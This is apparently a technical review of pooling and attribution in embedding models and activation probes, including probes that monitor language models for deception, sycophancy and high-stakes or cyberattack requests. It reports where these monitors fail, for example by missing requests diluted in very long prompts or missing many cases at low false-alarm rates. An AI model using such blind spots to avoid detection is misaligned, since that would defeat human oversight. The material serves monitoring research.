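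### Embedding models that keep one position

Embedding models built on generative language models often keep only the last token's vector, which *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes as a kind of summary of the whole text. However, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that a single vector compresses and filters the earlier context, and that pooling over all positions can recover some of what is missing.

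For these models, a map of the pooling step doesn't show which words shaped the embedding. To find that out, a researcher has to trace the embedding back through the layers with an input attribution method, or edit the text and measure how the embedding changes.

### The start of a long text

Recent work on long texts mostly compares passages rather than single words. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) compared the embedding of a whole text with separate embeddings of its beginning, middle and end. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the cosine similarities on one dataset were 0.87, 0.75 and 0.73. The beginning also had the highest similarity for most of the other models.

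This could be reasonable, since the opening of a text often summarises the rest. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) cites researchers who attribute the pattern to contrastive training and to writers' custom of putting the most important facts first. Another suggested cause is that developers cut off the ends of long training texts.

Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, separated the effect of position from that of content. They joined three to six Wikipedia articles into one document, embedded it with the articles in different orders, and compared each result with the embeddings of the individual articles. The document embedding was consistently closest to whichever article came first and usually furthest from those in second and third place. The effect of position was smaller in English and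 Chinese than in German, Italian, Korean or Hindi.

In jina-v3, one of the two models the researchers tested, the first article dominated the pooled embedding even though mean pooling weights all tokens equally. To look for a cause before pooling, they averaged the token vectors at each article's positions and compared the result with the embedding of that article alone. The match was best for the first article and worse for later ones, whose token vectors had changed more in the presence of the other text.

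The other model, mGTE, uses the vector of a marker at the start of the text. In its last six layers, this marker paid more attention to the first 128 tokens of text than to any later block of the same size. Schuhmacher and colleagues consider this a partial explanation, because the attention pattern did not always match the bias. When they changed the attention weights so that every block received the same total, the later articles became easier to find. This is stronger evidence than the attention pattern alone, because it shows that changing the weights changes the embedding. Neither model uses last-token pooling, so left-to-right models may have a different bias.

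Texts that cover several subjects raise another problem, which Gao and colleagues describe with a formula. Take k sentence vectors of length 1, and let C be their average distance from each other, measured as one minus the cosine. Their average distance from the mean-pooled vector is then:

distance = 1 − √(1 − C × (k − 1) / k)

The distance is 0.09 for ten similar sentences with C = 0.2 and 0.32 for ten more varied sentences with C = 0.6. The formula assumes that the model averages sentence vectors, but Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern when a real model encoded ten sentences as one text. The rank correlation between the two distances was 0.88. In a varied text, even the sentence with the largest share may therefore be only loosely related to the embedding, and a map whose shares always add up to 100% cannot show this.

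### Probes that score every token

An activation probe is a small classifier trained on the internal vectors of a language model, which stays unchanged. Developers use probes to flag deceptive answers or dangerous requests. Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model already produces the vectors.

The simplest probe is a direction, a list of numbers as long as a token vector. Each token's score is the dot product of its vector with this direction, and pooling combines these scores into an overall score for the text. Colouring each token by its score produces a heat map.

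With mean pooling, each token contributes its score divided by the number of tokens, and these contributions add up exactly to the probe's output. The map therefore includes the readout, unlike the max-pooling maps of 2018. With max pooling, the highest-scoring token alone determines the output, because a probe gives each token one score instead of one per dimension.

An attention probe uses one direction to score tokens and another to weight them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) plots each token's score and weight for a probe that detects conversations in which a language model's actions could have serious consequences. In one request, "jammer" had a high score, but "research" and "purposes" had the largest weights and lower scores. The probe classified the request as low-stakes.

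Suppose these were the only three tokens, with invented scores of 4 for "jammer" and −1 for each of the others, and attention weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The table shows each token's contribution under four pooling rules, where a positive total means high stakes.

| Pooling | jammer | research | purposes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Max | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
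| Attention | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Last token | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A heat map of the raw scores would look the same in every row, with "jammer" darkest, even though only two of the four rules flag the request. A map for an attention probe should therefore show the score multiplied by the weight.

Researchers usually train a separate direction for each pooling rule. A direction can be less accurate at positions it was not trained on, as *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found for directions trained on the last token. The study measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect ranking). Scoring every token and taking the maximum lowered the AUROC in all six cases, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. A heat map drawn with a last-token direction is therefore less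 trustworthy at other positions.

### Where the evidence is in the text

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on texts written by GPT-4o, using token vectors from a middle layer of Llama-3.3-70B. They compared six pooling rules on six other datasets, including medical notes and conversations with chatbots. Attention pooling, mean pooling and a variant that weights tokens by their own scores did best, and the strongest probes averaged an AUROC above 0.91. The last-token probe consistently did badly. The researchers think this is because the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of its tokens. Max pooling came close to the best rules only on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may be enough to indicate the stakes.

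Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested three kinds of pooling on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. For high-stakes conversations, the best mean-pooled probe reached 0.774, the attention probe 0.755, and the last-token probes about 0.69. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, a last-token probe did best, at 0.879, and the mean-pooled probes did worst.

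The difference probably arises because replies in the sycophancy data follow a template, such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Kyrgyzstan", where only the end shows whether the model has agreed with the user. Averaging dilutes this evidence with the words that all replies share. The attention probe can learn to give it more weight, and in one example it gave 38% of its weight to the token that repeated the user's answer. But honest replies also repeat the user's answer when the user is right. Bajwa and Poesio did not check whether their probes could distinguish these replies from sycophantic ones, so a dark final word may partly indicate agreement rather than sycophancy.

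Attention pooling is sometimes no better than other pooling methods at finding the relevant tokens. In one set of experiments in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), it did substantially worse than mean pooling on long answers. If harmful examples are rare in the training data, the probe gets little signal about which tokens matter. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* found last-token pooling best for texts about environmental topics and max pooling best for texts about social and governance topics.

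### Deception probes and identical words

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, trained deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B. According to Bajwa and Poesio, who built on their work, the training data were pairs of texts in which the model states the same fact after an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The probes scored each token and averaged the scores, and the token scores could also be drawn as heat maps. On a test set of role-played conversations, the best-known version, a logistic regression probe, reached an AUROC of 0.964. Bajwa and Poesio's best probe, trained on a smaller model, reached 0.706 on the same set.

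Another of their test sets contains 27 scenarios, each with an honest and a deceptive version. The question and answer are word for word the same in both, and only the background information before them differs. The probes scored only the answer, yet the best one reached 0.992, so a token's score in a heat map of deception can depend on the text before it.

Since the scored words were identical, the difference in scores must have come from the earlier context. A heat map would therefore colour the same words differently in the two versions. The darkest word in a deceptive answer may mark where the probe can most easily detect the model's information about the situation, rather than where the false statement is.

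Sometimes a single word does affect the classification. McKenzie and colleagues' probe flagged a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed "emergency". This deletion test confirms that the word caused the probe to misclassify the question.

A probe can be less specific than its name suggests. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) presents probes for 16 types of deception, and the probes' scores fall into a few clusters. In the cluster that includes forgery, exaggeration and white lies, the correlations between probes ranged from 0.84 to 0.97, so a probe named after forgery may be responding to something much more general.

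A pale map is also weak evidence that a text is honest. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsified information on records of AI agents at work. The probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but with a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms on neutral turns, it caught only 56.8% of the records with falsification, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at a false alarm rate of 1%.

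### A short request in a very long prompt

The choice of pooling rule matters most when a few relevant tokens are surrounded by many irrelevant ones. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts. The researchers then tested the probes on similar requests placed before, after or among large amounts of software code, and on harmless prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens.

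| Probe | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on harmless long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Attention within short windows | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% |

MultiMax gives each token several scores, keeps the highest of each kind and adds them up. The window probe calculates an attention-weighted average for every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

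Mean pooling fails because it dilutes the request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 200-token request has 0.02% of the weight, so its tokens could be very dark on a heat map but hardly affect the verdict. Max pooling avoids this, but more tokens mean more chances of an accidental high score. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering an alarm, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt about 59% of the time.

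The window probe is a compromise that requires a high score to persist over several neighbouring tokens, so a map of its output would highlight a phrase instead of a single word. Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but Kramár and colleagues report that this took 22 times the computing resources.

### Tracing a written answer to its sources

Researchers can ask which parts of the earlier text made a language model more likely to write a given passage, since a model writing an answer has no single pooled vector to divide among the words. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced a method for this called AT2, which can attribute a passage to a document in the prompt or to the thoughts that a reasoning model writes before its final answer.

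AT2 learns from ablations of the input. Training has three steps:

1. Take a passage that the model has written and divide the earlier text into sources, such as tokens or sentences.
2. Block each source with a probability of one half, so that the model cannot attend to it, and measure how likely the model still is to write the passage. Repeat this with different random selections.
3. Find a coefficient for each attention head so that the attention a source receives predicts the effect of blocking it.

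The score of a source s is then:

score(s) = Σ coefficient(h) × attention(h, s)

The sum runs over all attention heads h in all layers. Training used 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each. After training, scoring the sources of a new passage takes less than half as long as one run of the model, because it needs only the attention weights.

The separate coefficients are useful because attention heads do different things. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a report on an American football game. Its answer included a sentence listing the distances the report gave for Neil Rackers's field goals, which were 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head put large weights on the three numbers, while others put them on seemingly unrelated words. AT2 highlighted words related to the sentence, but a plain average over all heads gave the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token.

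Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores in two further ways. They blocked the five highest-scoring sources and measured how much less likely the passage became. They also blocked random sets of sources and checked whether the summed scores predicted the effect. AT2 did better than averaged attention and gradients in both tests, for both documents and thoughts. It did about as well as a method that runs many new ablations for every passage.

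These results bear on the earlier dispute about attention as an explanation. Raw attention weights were an unreliable guide for some models, but weights calibrated against ablations predicted the effect of removing a source well. The tests establish only that the calibrated weights can predict this effect.

AT2 adds up separate scores, so it cannot fully represent sources that can replace each other. This matters for written reasoning, which often repeats information. If a model copies "27, 21 and 25" from the report into its thoughts before answering, blocking those numbers in the report might hardly change the answer.

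### A question with two steps

Suppose someone asked a model for the total distance of Rackers' three field goals, which is 73 yards. The model might add 27 and 21 to get 48, then add 25. Or it might first add 21 and 25, which appear together in the report, to get 46, then add 27.

Changing any of the three numbers changes the correct answer in both cases, so a perfectly accurate map of the input could be the same for both calculations. It would identify the numbers that the model used, but not whether the model had calculated 48 or 46 as an intermediate result. If the model wrote "21 + 25 = 46" in its thoughts, blocking that sentence would test whether the answer depended on it. But a small effect would be hard to interpret, because the model could still redo the sum from the report.

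In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) give evidence that a model can produce the same output through different internal processes. They used the model Qwen3-8B to generate 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions, then traced each answer to internal features. Some answers with similar meanings depended on different features, and some with different meanings depended on similar ones.

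An intervention on the model's internal vectors could show which of the two ways of adding it used. A researcher could find a representation of 48 and replace it with one of 50. If the model was using 48 as an intermediate result, its answer should rise from 73 to 75. If it had calculated 46 instead, the answer should stay the same. Finding 48 with a probe would not be enough, because a model can hold information that it does not use for the answer.

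Bajwa and Poesio's experiments show how much detecting a property can differ from influencing the model. They used their probe directions as detectors and also added them to the model's internal vectors, a technique called steering. They steered the model while it read low-stakes conversations, then asked it whether the stakes were high. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means a shift as large as the normal difference between low-stakes and high-stakes conversations.

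One direction came from logistic regression, and the other was the difference between the average vectors of the two classes. Logistic regression was the better detector, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.737. But at the strongest setting, its direction shifted the model's judgement by only 0.32, compared with 1.34 for the difference of averages. A heat map drawn with the more accurate detector would have used the direction with less influence on the model. The pattern was different for sycophancy, where the direction from the attention probe had the most consistent effect.

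The result also depended on which output the researchers measured. Steering with the difference of averages strongly changed the model's judgement of the conversations but hardly changed the replies it wrote. Another language model rated these replies for high-stakes behaviour on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. Nobody checked these ratings against human judgement, and each average covers just 24 replies.

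Steering shows that adding a direction can affect a model's output, but not that the model relies on that direction when no one adds it. For the football question, replacing 48 with 50 would be a more specific test, because researchers could predict the exact answer the model should give.
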